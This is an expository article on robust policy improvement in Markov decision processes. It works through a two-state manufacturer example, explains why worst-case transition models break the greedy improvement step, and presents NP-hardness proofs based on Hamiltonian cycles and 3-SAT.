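# Robust policy improvement against the worst plausible transition model: why it is hard and when it becomes easy

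## Markov decision processes and the ordinary greedy step

Robust policy improvement is the problem of choosing a rule for acting when the decision maker is unsure how the world will respond. The usual approach is to consider every response that seems plausible and pick the rule with the best worst-case result. The problem is part of the theory of Markov decision processes, which describes repeated choice under chance mathematically. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates that theory to the late 1940s and 1950s, when people used it mostly for operations research problems such as managing stock over time. In the ordinary version, the decision maker knows the odds, and a simple procedure finds the best rule quickly. The robust version is hard mainly because parts of that procedure stop working.

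### A manufacturer with two states

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and, in each state, a set of actions. At each time step, an agent observes the current state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves by chance to a next state. The transition model gives the probability P(s,a,s') of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

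An exercise from MIT's 2015 course on dynamic programming is small enough to work by hand. A manufacturer is either in state 1, where it makes money, or in state 2, where it loses money. It chooses whether to advertise in state 1 and whether to pay for research in state 2.

| State | Action | Reward now | Chance of state 1 next | Chance of state 2 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advertise | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
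| 1 | don't advertise | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | research | −5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | don't research | −3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each kind of spending costs the manufacturer 2 now and raises the chance of being in state 1 at the next step by 0.3.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much later rewards count. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.9. If the manufacturer never spends anything and passes through states 1, 2 and 1, the first three rewards contribute 6 − 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 6 = 8.16. The return is the expected value of the infinite sum of discounted rewards over all possible paths.

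A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier. Either kind may be randomised, meaning that it chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. The manufacturer has two choices in each of two states, so it has four stationary policies without randomisation.

The value function of a policy lists the return from each starting state. For the policy that never spends, write v(1) and v(2) for the two values. Starting in state 1, the manufacturer collects 6 and is then in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance, one step later, so

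v(1) = 6 + 0.9 × (0.5 v(1) + 0.5 v(2))

v(2) = −3 + 0.9 × (0.4 v(1) + 0.6 v(2)).

Two equations in two unknowns give v(1) = 15.49 and v(2) = 5.60. If a coin toss decides the starting state, the return is the average, 10.55. The general form of these equations, for a policy π that takes action π(s) in state s, is

v(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s,π(s),s') v(s'),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all next states s'. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, after Richard Bellman, who coined the term "dynamic programming". For a randomised policy one averages the right-hand side over the actions. Because γ is below 1 the equations always have exactly one solution. (Rewards can also depend on the next state. When the odds are known nothing is lost by replacing such a reward with its average, but that shortcut is not always available once the odds are in doubt.)

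### The greedy step and why it never hurts

Suppose the manufacturer currently never spends, and wants to do better. The ordinary greedy step goes to each state and asks which action would be best for one step, if the old policy took over again afterwards. The score of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s') v(s').

In state 1, advertising has a value of 4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 15.49 + 0.2 × 5.60) = 16.16, against 15.49 for not advertising. In state 2, research has a value of 6.27, against 5.60 for no research. So the greedy policy is to advertise in state 1 and do research in state 2. Solving the Bellman equation for this policy gives values of 22.20 in state 1 and 12.31 in state 2.

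The improvement is much larger than the one-step scores suggested because those scores count only one round of spending, while the new policy spends every time. With a known transition model, repeating an action that looks good once cannot leave the manufacturer worse off, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Call the old policy π, its value function v, and the greedy policy π'. For any list of values u, let T'u be the result of following π' for one step and then collecting u at the next state:

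(T'u)(s) = r(s,π'(s)) + γ Σ P(s,π'(s),s') u(s').

In every state T'v is at least v, because π' takes the highest-scoring action and the old action was one of the candidates. T' also preserves order, meaning that if u is at least w in every state, then T'u is at least T'w, because the probabilities multiplying them are never negative. Applying T' to both sides of the first inequality therefore gives that T'T'v is at least T'v, which is at least v. Repeating this shows that applying T' to v any number of times gives a value of at least v. After n applications, this is the value of following π' for n steps and then going back to π. The contribution from π is multiplied by γⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the limit is the value of π', which is therefore at least v in every state.

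The argument relies on one transition model from beginning to end: the same P produces v, the one-step scores and the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the result to Ronald Howard's 1960 book. Bellman had published related ideas in 1957, but Howard (2002) recalled that he did not know of them when he wrote his thesis that year, though he allowed that they might have influenced him indirectly through an adviser. The theorem is still in everyday use, and *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, includes much the same proof.

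Howard's method, policy iteration, alternates the two operations: evaluate the policy, take a greedy step, evaluate again. In the example a second greedy step compares 22.20 with 21.53 in state 1 and 12.31 with 11.64 in state 2. Nothing changes, so the process stops. It can only stop at a best policy, because the values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s') v(s') ],

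which has a single solution. No policy of any kind can beat that solution. A history-dependent or randomised policy still has to play some mix of actions at each step, and the average of several scores cannot exceed the largest of them. With known odds, then, the agent needs neither memory nor dice. It also does not need to know where it will start, since the same policy is best from every state. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal. Policy iteration gets there fast, too: each round shrinks the largest remaining gap to the best values by at least the factor γ.

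The theorem's "never worse" guarantee applies to the value of every state, not just the return from one starting point. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a policy takes the wrong action at the start and again at the next state. The return from the start stays at zero until both mistakes are corrected, although correcting the second alone raises the value of the state where it occurs.

### Why one state at a time is enough

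The greedy step compared the actions in each of the two states separately, then combined the best ones into a policy. This is convenient, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

Part of the explanation is that, with v held fixed, the only parts of the policy and the transition model that affect the score in state 1 are the action taken there and the probabilities of moving out of it. The return does not separate by state in this way. Grand-Clément writes out the return for a small problem with two decisions in a row, and it contains the probability of an action at one state multiplied by the probability of an action at the next. Because of such products, the return is not in general concave in the policy, so the standard tools of convex optimisation do not apply to it directly. The greedy step avoids these products by holding the values of the next states fixed while it chooses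 an action.

The rest of the explanation is that any action in state 1 can be combined with any action in state 2. The set of stationary policies is a product, meaning that a policy consists of one action or mix of actions for each state, and the choice at one state doesn't limit the choices at another. Here are the manufacturer's four policies, with their values from state 1 and state 2.

| | Don't research | Research |
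|---|---|---|
| Don't advertise | 15.49 and 5.60 | 18.05 and 8.73 |
| Advertise | 20.31 and 9.38 | 22.20 and 12.31 |

Every combination of actions is allowed, so the best actions for the two states can always be chosen together. With 20 states and five actions, there are about 95 trillion deterministic stationary policies, but a greedy step requires comparing only 100 scores.

Suppose the manufacturer can afford to advertise or do research, but not both. Comparing the actions in each state separately still favours spending in both states, which gives a policy that exceeds the budget. The one-step gains don't show which expense to choose, because spending gains 0.67 in each state. Advertising alone is clearly better than research alone from both starting states, but the manufacturer has to evaluate and compare whole policies to find that out. With many states and a rule that links the choices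 across them, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially.

### When the transition model is wrong

So far the manufacturer has known that advertising leads to state 1 with probability 0.8. In practice, such a number usually comes from past records or a simulator. A finite set of records rarely matches the true probabilities exactly. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, also lists corrupted data, noisy collection and factors that the modeller overlooked as sources of error, and notes that the resulting policies often fail in use. Simulators are especially prone to overlooked factors, since they contain only what their builders thought to include.

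A small error in the estimated transition probabilities can change which action the greedy step chooses. Grand-Clément's smallest example has a start state with two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead straight back to the start. The first action is best if p is above one half, and the second is best if p is below it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and p is estimated at 0.55 but is really 0.45. The greedy step then chooses the first action, which has a true return of 2.13, although the second would have returned 2.61.

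The manufacturer's case is more instructive because the error can make an improvement step lower the policy's true values. Suppose the 0.8 is an estimate from ten periods of advertising, eight of which led to state 1, while the true probability is 0.7 and all the other numbers are correct. Starting again from the policy that never spends, the greedy step scores advertising at 16.16 using the estimate and adopts it. With the true probability, the score is 15.27, below the 15.49 for doing nothing. If the manufacturer starts advertising and changes nothing else, the true values fall from 15.49 and 5.60 to 14.11 and 4.52. The improvement theorem still holds, but it guarantees an improvement only under the transition model used in the calculation, which here differs from the true one.

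Running policy iteration to the end widens the gap. Under the estimated model, the best policy is to advertise and do research, with a value of 22.20 from state 1, but its true value is 15.70. The policy that is actually best is to do research and never advertise, which is worth 18.05. An error of 0.1 in one probability left the manufacturer with less than three quarters of the calculated return and a worse policy than one it had already considered.

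The manufacturer can easily make the wrong choice through sampling error alone. The greedy step from the never-spend policy switches to advertising once the estimated probability passes about 0.725. If the true probability is 0.7, switching is a mistake, but ten observations will include eight or more successes, enough to cause the switch, about 38% of the time. Because the true probability is so close to the switching point, the chance of error is still about 30% with a hundred observations and falls to about 5% only with a thousand. Taking a maximum over actions adds to the problem, since an action whose estimates happen to be too high is more likely to be chosen.

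That is only one row of the table, and a problem with 20 states and five actions has 100 rows, each a list of 20 probabilities. In the high-stakes settings Russel has in mind, the agent often has a fixed set of past records and cannot collect more.

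## The worst-case objective and what it breaks

The manufacturer mistook an estimate for the truth. It could instead work with an ambiguity set, the set of all transition models that it regards as plausible. (Many authors say "uncertainty set", and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives both names.) For each policy, the manufacturer finds the lowest return that any model in the set would produce, then picks the policy whose lowest return is highest.

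### From one model to a set of models

Suppose the manufacturer trusts every number in its table except the 0.8, and believes only that advertising leads back to state 1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The ambiguity set then contains one transition model for each number in that range. State 1 is worth more than state 2 under all four policies, so any policy that advertises does worst at 0.7. A policy that never advertises earns the same across the whole range. These are the returns from state 1:

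| Policy | Return if the estimate of 0.8 is right | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| Research only | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Advertise only | 20.31 | 14.11 |
| Advertise and research | 22.20 | 15.70 |

Research without advertising has the highest worst-case return. Randomising or using past history would not help, because no policy's worst-case return can exceed its return at 0.7, where the best achievable return is 18.05. But if 0.8 is correct, the manufacturer gives up 4.15 by choosing this policy.

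In general, write 𝒫 for the ambiguity set and R(π,P) for the return of policy π under transition model P, from a given distribution over starting states. The objective is

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π,P) ].

The bracket is the worst-case return of π. The maximum is over all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones. The minimum is over single models, each of which governs every step, so the agent can change its behaviour over time but the unknown probabilities stay the same. Grand-Clément proves that a best policy always exists, and that some model attains the minimum whenever the set of models is closed (includes its boundary).

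Authors often describe the minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst model for it. The adversary is imaginary, but it helps in tracking what each side knows when it chooses. The agent has to choose its policy before it sees the model. If it could see the model first, it would do at least as well and usually better.

Starting in 1939, Abraham Wald developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcomes, for use in statistics. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Satia and Lave with first applying it to uncertain parameters in Markov decision processes, in 1973. A decision maker could instead average over the plausible models, or judge a decision by the return it will reach with 90% probability. Benyamine, Grand-Clément, Petrik and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov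 Decision Processes*, use risk measures to study such rules in general. The worst case is the most cautious of these measures.

One attraction of the worst case is that it combines easily with statistics. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use past observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and take that region as the ambiguity set. Whenever the true model lies in the set, the policy's true return is at least its worst-case return, simply because the worst case is a minimum over a set that includes the truth. So the computed figure is a promise that holds with at least 95% confidence. The manufacturer's range of 0.7 to 0.9 would not pass this test. Eight successes in ten trials give a standard 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.97. (The choice of policy would be the same, since advertising only looks worse at lower probabilities.)

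Wiesemann's lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the approach on the task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, using four measurements of position and speed. When the model divided each measurement into 15 steps, ordinary optimisation kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. With a cruder model of ten steps, ordinary optimisation managed 2.45 seconds and optimising for the worst case managed 15.77. When the transition probabilities were estimated with errors, the results were 4.68 and 15.76 seconds. This is one simulated task, and in both cases the robust policy recovered only about half of the original performance.

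### Three problems with similar names

The literature uses "evaluation" and "improvement" for several different computations. Goyal and Grand-Clement call the entire max-min problem "policy improvement", and call the inner minimum "policy evaluation". In Wiesemann's slides, "policy improvement" is the label for the greedy step inside policy iteration, which is a far smaller job. Longer names avoid the confusion:

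| Name | What the agent starts with | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy evaluation | one policy | the worst-case return of that policy |
| Robust policy improvement problem | only the ambiguity set | a policy with the highest worst-case return |
| Robust greedy step | a list of values, one per state | for each state, the mix of actions with the best worst-case one-step score |

Robust policy evaluation looks like the easy one, since the policy doesn't change, but for a general ambiguity set it is already NP-hard.

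The robust greedy step follows the ordinary one closely. Take a list of values v. In state s, the agent chooses probabilities π(s,a) for the actions, and the score of that mix is the lowest one-step outcome that any model in the set allows. The robust Bellman operator T turns v into the list of best scores:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in 𝒫 of Σ π(s,a) P(s,a,s') [ r(s,a,s') + γ v(s') ],

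where the sum runs over actions a and next states s'. The reward now depends on the next state, because replacing it with an average would require the very probabilities that are in doubt.

For the manufacturer, we start again from the policy of spending nothing. At the worst probability, 0.7, advertising scores 15.27 and not advertising scores 15.49, so the robust greedy step does not change the action in state 1. In state 2 it switches to research, as before. One step reaches the policy with the best worst-case return, and a second step changes nothing.

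For any ambiguity set, if two lists of values differ by at most d in every state, their scores under the operator T differ by at most γd, because averaging, minimising and maximising cannot increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. So exactly one list v* satisfies Tv* = v*. The policy that attains the scores in Tv* has a return of at least v* from every state under any single model P in the set. Following the policy for one step under P and then collecting v* yields at least v*, because v* is computed with the worst model at each state. Repeating the step under P, as in the proof for the ordinary greedy step, gives the bound on the policy's return.

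So v* is always a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee, but for a general ambiguity set it may be far too low, and the corresponding policy may be far from the best. This is because T takes the minimum separately for each state and step, whereas the objective uses a single model for all states and steps. Grand-Clément's examples show several ways this difference matters.

### An agent that remembers can do better

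In Grand-Clément's smallest example, the first action reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If the ambiguity set contains only the two models p = 0 and p = 1, one action always reaches the good state and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which.

A stationary policy takes the first action with some fixed probability x. It reaches the good state with probability x if p is 1 and 1 − x if p is 0, so the worst case is the smaller of the two, and the best choice is x = 1/2. Rewards arrive on every second step, so the return is

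(1/2) × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = (1/2) γ/(1 − γ²),

which is 2.37 when γ is 0.9.

An agent with a memory can toss a coin the first time and look at what happens. If it lands in the good state it repeats the same action for ever, and if it lands in the bad state it switches to the other one for ever. It wins half the time on the first trip and every time after that, whichever model is true. Its return is

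γ (1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)),

or 4.29. This is the most that any policy can guarantee. Whatever the agent does on the first trip, its chances of success under the two models add up to 1, so it cannot have more than an even chance under both. An agent that knew p from the start would earn 4.74, so ignorance costs the learner only the 0.45 that it loses, on average, on its first trip.

The robust Bellman operator does not account for any of this. Its fixed point gives the start state a value of 2.37 because the calculation chooses the worst model afresh at each visit, ignoring what the agent has already observed. Memory doesn't help when the transition probabilities are known, but here the agent can use past transitions to infer the model.

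The advantage disappears if the ambiguity set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging the two models gives every p from 0 to 1, including p = 1/2. At p = 1/2 both actions reach the good state half the time, so observing transitions doesn't help a policy choose between them. Every policy earns 2.37 under that model, so no policy can have a higher worst-case return. The stationary coin toss earns 2.37 under every p and is therefore optimal.

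The learner that fixes its action after one trial still does at least as well as the coin-tosser under every model in the set, and better under nearly all of them. It succeeds on each later trip with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. At p = 0.9 this probability is 0.82, and the learner's return is about 3.60, compared with 2.37 for the coin-tosser. The worst-case objective rates the two as equal because it depends only on their returns at p = 1/2.

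Convexity also helps less when the agent cannot randomise, because such an agent can still gain by keeping count of its steps. With all values of p in the set, its worst-case return is zero if it always takes the same action. If it alternates between the two actions, it guarantees 2.12. The worst case is then p = 0, when only every second trip earns a reward.

The two-model example comes from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), who worked through 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may do. They found that the robust Bellman equation tends to fail exactly where the agent can learn something about a fixed adversary. If the adversary may instead pick a new p at every step, the agent learns nothing about the second trip from the outcome of the first, and the equation gives the right answer again, even for the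 two-model set, provided the agent can randomise. Whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed is therefore part of the problem statement, and a modeller has to decide it from knowledge of the application. For example, an unmeasured property of a machine probably stays fixed, but the behaviour of a market may change.

When the model does stay fixed, learning helps more as the agent looks further ahead. In the example, the learner's return is a fraction (1 + γ²)/2 of what an agent that knew p would get, which is about 90% at γ = 0.9 and 99% at γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues use standard reinforcement learning methods to construct a history-dependent policy that becomes optimal in this sense as γ approaches 1. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, drop discounting and consider only the long-run average reward. They prove that a policy has the best possible worst-case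 average reward if its expected regret, the total shortfall against an agent that knows the model, grows more slowly than time under every model in the set, since its average shortfall then goes to zero. This holds even when the ambiguity set links the probabilities of different states.

Grand-Clément points out that with a fixed discount factor, an agent can stop using its memory after a while with little loss, because later rewards are heavily discounted. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the discounted total. But a policy that may depend on everything in those 66 steps is still far too large to write down in general, and the number of steps grows without limit as the tolerated loss shrinks.

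### One unknown number in two places

The next example leaves no room for learning, and the state-by-state method still fails. The agent starts in state A or state B, takes one action and collects one reward. (Grand-Clément gets this effect by setting γ to 0.) The same unknown number p, anywhere between 0 and 1, governs the transitions out of both states. The expected rewards are:

| State | First action | Second action |
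|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − p | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2p − 1 |

An agent that knows it will start in A should take the first action, which yields at least 0, whereas the second always yields −1. An agent that knows it will start in B should also take the first action, because p could be 0, in which case the second yields −1. Randomizing between the actions in either state lowers the worst case.

Now let a coin toss decide the starting state. An agent that takes the first action in both states earns (1 − p)/2 on average, which falls to 0 when p is 1. Suppose that in B it mixes the two actions evenly instead. Its average return is then

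(1/2)(1 − p) + (1/2)(1/2)(2p − 1) = 1/4,

whatever p is. In A the agent loses when p is large, and in B the second action gains when p is large, so half a dose of the second action cancels the risk exactly. No policy guarantees more than 1/4, and no policy without randomisation guarantees more than 0.

The best policy therefore depends on the distribution over starting states. Mixing in B is optimal when a coin toss decides the start, but not when the agent is certain to start in B. So no policy is uniformly optimal, with or without memory. In the ordinary problem, a policy that is best from every state is also best from any random start, because its return is the average of its returns from the individual states. This doesn't hold for worst-case returns, because the model that is worst on average need not be the worst for any particular start.

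In this example, the robust greedy step makes the best policy worse. That policy guarantees 1/4. In state B, the step chooses the mix of actions with the best worst-case score, which excludes the second action because it could lose 1. The new policy takes the first action everywhere, and its worst-case return from the random start is 0.

This happens because the robust Bellman operator picks the worst p separately in each state. The scores in the table use p = 1 in state A and p = 0 in state B, but no model in the ambiguity set has both. The operator therefore protects the agent against combinations that cannot occur, as if the ambiguity set were its rectangular hull, the smallest set containing all such combinations. The shared p links the states much as the manufacturer's limited budget did, but it constrains the transition models.

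### Several worst-case models for one policy

A policy can have several models that give its worst-case return, and its values can differ between them. This undermines the approach of finding one such model for the current policy, computing the values under it, and taking an ordinary greedy step against those values.

In Grand-Clément's example, the agent chooses between two actions at a start state. The first leads to a state that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, and the second leads to a fork. At the fork, the first action leads with probability q to a state that gives −1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives 1 at every step forever. The second action swaps those probabilities. Only q is uncertain, and it can be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the three permanent states have values 5, −10 and 10.

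Grand-Clément's policy takes the first action at the start and mixes its actions at the fork, but the consequence is clearer for a policy that takes the first action in both places. That policy never reaches the fork, so its return is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for every q, and every model in the set is a worst-case model. The value of the fork, however, is 9(1 − 2q), which ranges from 9 to −9 depending on q.

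Suppose the agent picks the worst-case model with q = 0. The fork then has a value of 9, so going there scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the ordinary greedy step switches from the safe income to the fork. Once the agent goes there, q matters, and the worst case is q = 1, so the worst-case return drops from 4.5 to −8.1. Had the agent picked q = 1 instead, going to the fork would have scored −8.1 and the greedy step would have kept the safe income. Both models are worst cases for the old policy, so its worst-case return gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

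The proof that a greedy step never makes a policy worse assumes a fixed transition model. Under the worst-case objective, changing the policy can change which model is worst, so the proof no longer applies.

The agent can avoid the problem in this example by taking its greedy steps against the model with q = 1, which gives every state its lowest possible value at once. It then never chooses the fork. This works because q affects only one state, but the same approach fails in the example with states A and B. Under the policy that guarantees 1/4, every p is a worst-case model for the random start, and the values of A and B are 1 − p and p − 1/2. Changing p to lower one value raises the other, so no model in the set gives both states their lowest values.

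## Why finding the worst transition model is NP-hard

If an adversary cannot build the worst model one state at a time, it has to compare whole models. With many states and many linked probabilities, that comparison can take impractically long, even for a fixed policy.

Fixing the policy reduces the problem to a Markov chain, a table with one row per state that lists the chances of moving to each next state. Robust policy evaluation then means finding the table in the ambiguity set with the lowest return. *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, by Goh, Bayati and colleagues, uses this approach to compare a new bowel-cancer screening test with colonoscopy when all the uncertain probabilities turn out badly at once. On the best estimates, the test cost about two thirds as much as colonoscopy per expected year of life. It still cost only about 85% as much after allowing for the uncertainty and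 assuming that repeated tests always err together. The calculation was quick because the model kept the rows of the table essentially separate, and the paper proves that without such a structure the problem is NP-hard.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A new problem can be proved NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a known NP-hard problem.

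### A round trip inside an ambiguity set

Goh and colleagues start from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a set of vertices joined by one-way edges has a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, as Richard Karp proved in 1972.

To turn a graph with n vertices into a robust evaluation problem, let each vertex be a state. There is a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide. State 1, where the agent starts, pays a reward of 1 at every visit, and the other states pay nothing. The ambiguity set contains every table P that meets these conditions:

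- P(i,j) is zero wherever the graph has no edge from i to j;
- the entries of each row add up to 1;
- the entries of each column add up to 1.

Such a table is "doubly stochastic". The row condition holds for any table of transition probabilities. The column condition links the states. For example, if state 3 always moves to state 1, no other state can move there. All the conditions are linear, so the set of these tables is a convex polytope, a region with finitely many flat faces.

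The adversary wants the agent to come back to state 1 as late as possible. Let τ be the number of steps until the first return. Each return puts the agent back where it began, so the return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] R, where E denotes the expected value. Therefore

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

Because of the column condition, the agent takes at most n steps on average to return to state 1. Since each column adds up to 1, an agent that is equally likely to be in any of the n states now is equally likely to be in any of them after one more step. In the long run, it therefore spends equal time in every state it can reach. If it can reach m of the n states, counting state 1, it returns to state 1 once every m steps on average.

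The other ingredient is Jensen's inequality. The curve γ^t bends upwards as t grows, so the average of γ^τ is at least γ raised to the average of τ. An agent that returns after 2 or 6 steps with equal chance has an average γ^τ of (0.81 + 0.53)/2 = 0.67 at γ = 0.9, against 0.66 for one that always returns after 4. Variation in the return time always raises R. Putting the two facts together,

E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^m ≥ γ^n, so R ≥ 1/(1 − γ^n).

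If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can reach this bound by choosing the transition table that follows the cycle with probability 1, because the reward then arrives once every n steps.

The adversary cannot reach this bound in a graph without a Hamiltonian cycle. Reaching it requires the agent to return to state 1 after exactly n steps every time. Every state the agent might occupy one step before returning must therefore lead to state 1 with probability 1, since otherwise the agent would sometimes return late. Column 1 adds up to 1, so there can be only one such state, u. The agent cannot visit u earlier in the trip, because it would then return too soon. Similarly, every state it might occupy one step before u must lead to u with probability 1, and column u has room for only one such state. Working back to the start gives n different states in a single round trip, which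 is a Hamiltonian cycle. Grand-Clément finishes the proof differently, using Birkhoff's theorem that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of tables without any randomness.

So anyone who could quickly compute the worst-case return could compare it with 1/(1 − γ^n) to find out whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Goh and colleagues need γ to be rational so that a computer can make this comparison exactly. Graphs that allow no doubly stochastic table have no Hamiltonian cycle, and a quick test identifies them. *Directed graphs, Hamiltonicity and doubly stochastic matrices* (Borkar, Ejov and Filar, 2004) had already used Markov chains to study Hamiltonian cycles, and Goh and colleagues credit a later paper by the same three with a more complicated proof of a closely related fact.

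### Four vertices

With four vertices and γ = 0.9, a cycle through all four vertices gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91. If the agent follows a three-cycle while the fourth vertex has an edge to itself, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9³) = 3.69. If it moves back and forth between state 1 and one other state, the return is 5.26.

Those three figures are for deterministic tables, but the adversary may also choose random transitions. In one example graph, state 1 leads only to state 2, state 2 leads to states 3 and 4, and each of these leads back to state 1 or to itself. The graph has no Hamiltonian cycle because no edge joins states 3 and 4. Let λ be the probability of moving from state 2 to state 3. The column condition then determines the other probabilities, so state 3 moves to state 1 with probability λ and state 4 does so with probability 1 − λ. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, the agent follows a three-state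 cycle and its return is 3.69.

At λ = 1/2 the agent reaches state 3 or 4 after two steps and then has an even chance of returning to state 1 at each step. It takes four steps on average to get back, the same as a full round trip, but the number varies. E[γ^τ] is 0.663 and R is 2.96, the lowest return in the set but slightly above the 2.91 that would prove that a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

Without the column condition, the adversary could choose each row independently. It would send the agent from state 2 to state 3 and keep it there for ever, so the return would be 1, the reward at the start. A state-by-state calculation gives this value, which doesn't depend on round trips.

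### Forcing yes-or-no choices

Wiesemann and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for the same kind of ambiguity set, a convex polyhedron. With the policy fixed, deciding whether the worst-case return exceeds a given value is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning that the problem remains NP-hard even if all the numbers in its description are small.

The proof in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) translates integer programming, where the unknowns must be whole numbers, into robust evaluation. Probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so the translation has to make the values between 0 and 1 unattractive to the adversary, which a simple construction can do.

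Another NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each clause has at most three parts, as in "x or y or not z". We represent each variable by an unknown probability x_i, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and turn each clause into an inequality. The example clause becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1. The ambiguity set has one model for every list of probabilities that satisfies all the inequalities.

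From the start, the chain moves to one of n branches with equal chance. On branch i it must pass two gates, the first with probability x_i and the second with probability 1 − x_i. If it passes both, it reaches a state that pays a single reward of 1. The return is

(γ³/n) × Σ x_i (1 − x_i).

This is zero only if every x_i is 0 or 1, and in that case the values form a true/false assignment that satisfies the formula. So the worst-case return is zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

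A formula with two variables illustrates the reduction. The clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" require x and y to be equal and between 1/2 and 1. The adversary sets both to 1, and the return is 0. Adding "not x or not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The only transition model left has x = y = 1/2, and its return is 0.18 at γ = 0.9.

Both ambiguity sets are convex. Convexity removed the advantage of memory in the coin-toss example, but it does not help here because the return is not convex. The function x(1 − x) is lowest at its two ends and highest in the middle. With n variables there can be up to 2ⁿ low points, and the adversary cannot tell by moving towards a nearby one whether another is lower.

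### What the theorems rule out

Both constructions have only one policy, so the hardness comes entirely from the inner minimum. The full robust policy improvement problem is at least as hard, since it includes these cases. Finding the *best* plausible model is no easier because, as Goh and colleagues note, it is the same problem with the signs of the rewards reversed.

The conclusion depends on P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not easy to find. If P equaled NP, NP-hardness would no longer be a reason to expect robust evaluation to be slow. Nobody had proved P ≠ NP by 3 December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered two new proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both released on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials.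 Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which researchers have treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself since the late 1970s.

If γ stays fixed, the Hamiltonian-cycle proof establishes little about how hard approximate evaluation is. For a graph with 100 vertices at γ = 0.9, a cycle through all 100 vertices has a return of 1.0000266 and a 99-cycle has a return of 1.0000295. Evaluating the return to four decimal places does not distinguish them, so the proof leaves open whether evaluation to that accuracy is easy.

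Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, conclude from strong NP-hardness that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the worst-case return in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε), which is roughly proportional to the number of correct digits. Ordinary evaluation with a known model meets that standard, since repeatedly applying the Bellman equation gains a digit every 22 rounds at γ = 0.9. Li and colleagues think the best realistic hope for the robust case is a running time polynomial in 1/ε, so that each additional digit multiplies the time by a constant factor.

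The 3-SAT construction limits even that hope. If the formula has no solution, then in every model at least one x_i lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If none did, we could round each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The parts of each clause add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/3. Since that part is not in the middle range, it would round up to true, and the rounded values would satisfy a formula that has no solution. An x_i in the middle range contributes at least 2/9 to the sum, so at γ = 0.9 the worst-case return is at least 0.162/n. An algorithm with an error below 0.08/n could therefore decide whether any formula has a solution. If its running time were polynomial in both the problem's size and 1/ε, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The argument does not apply to a coarse tolerance that does not shrink as the problem grows.

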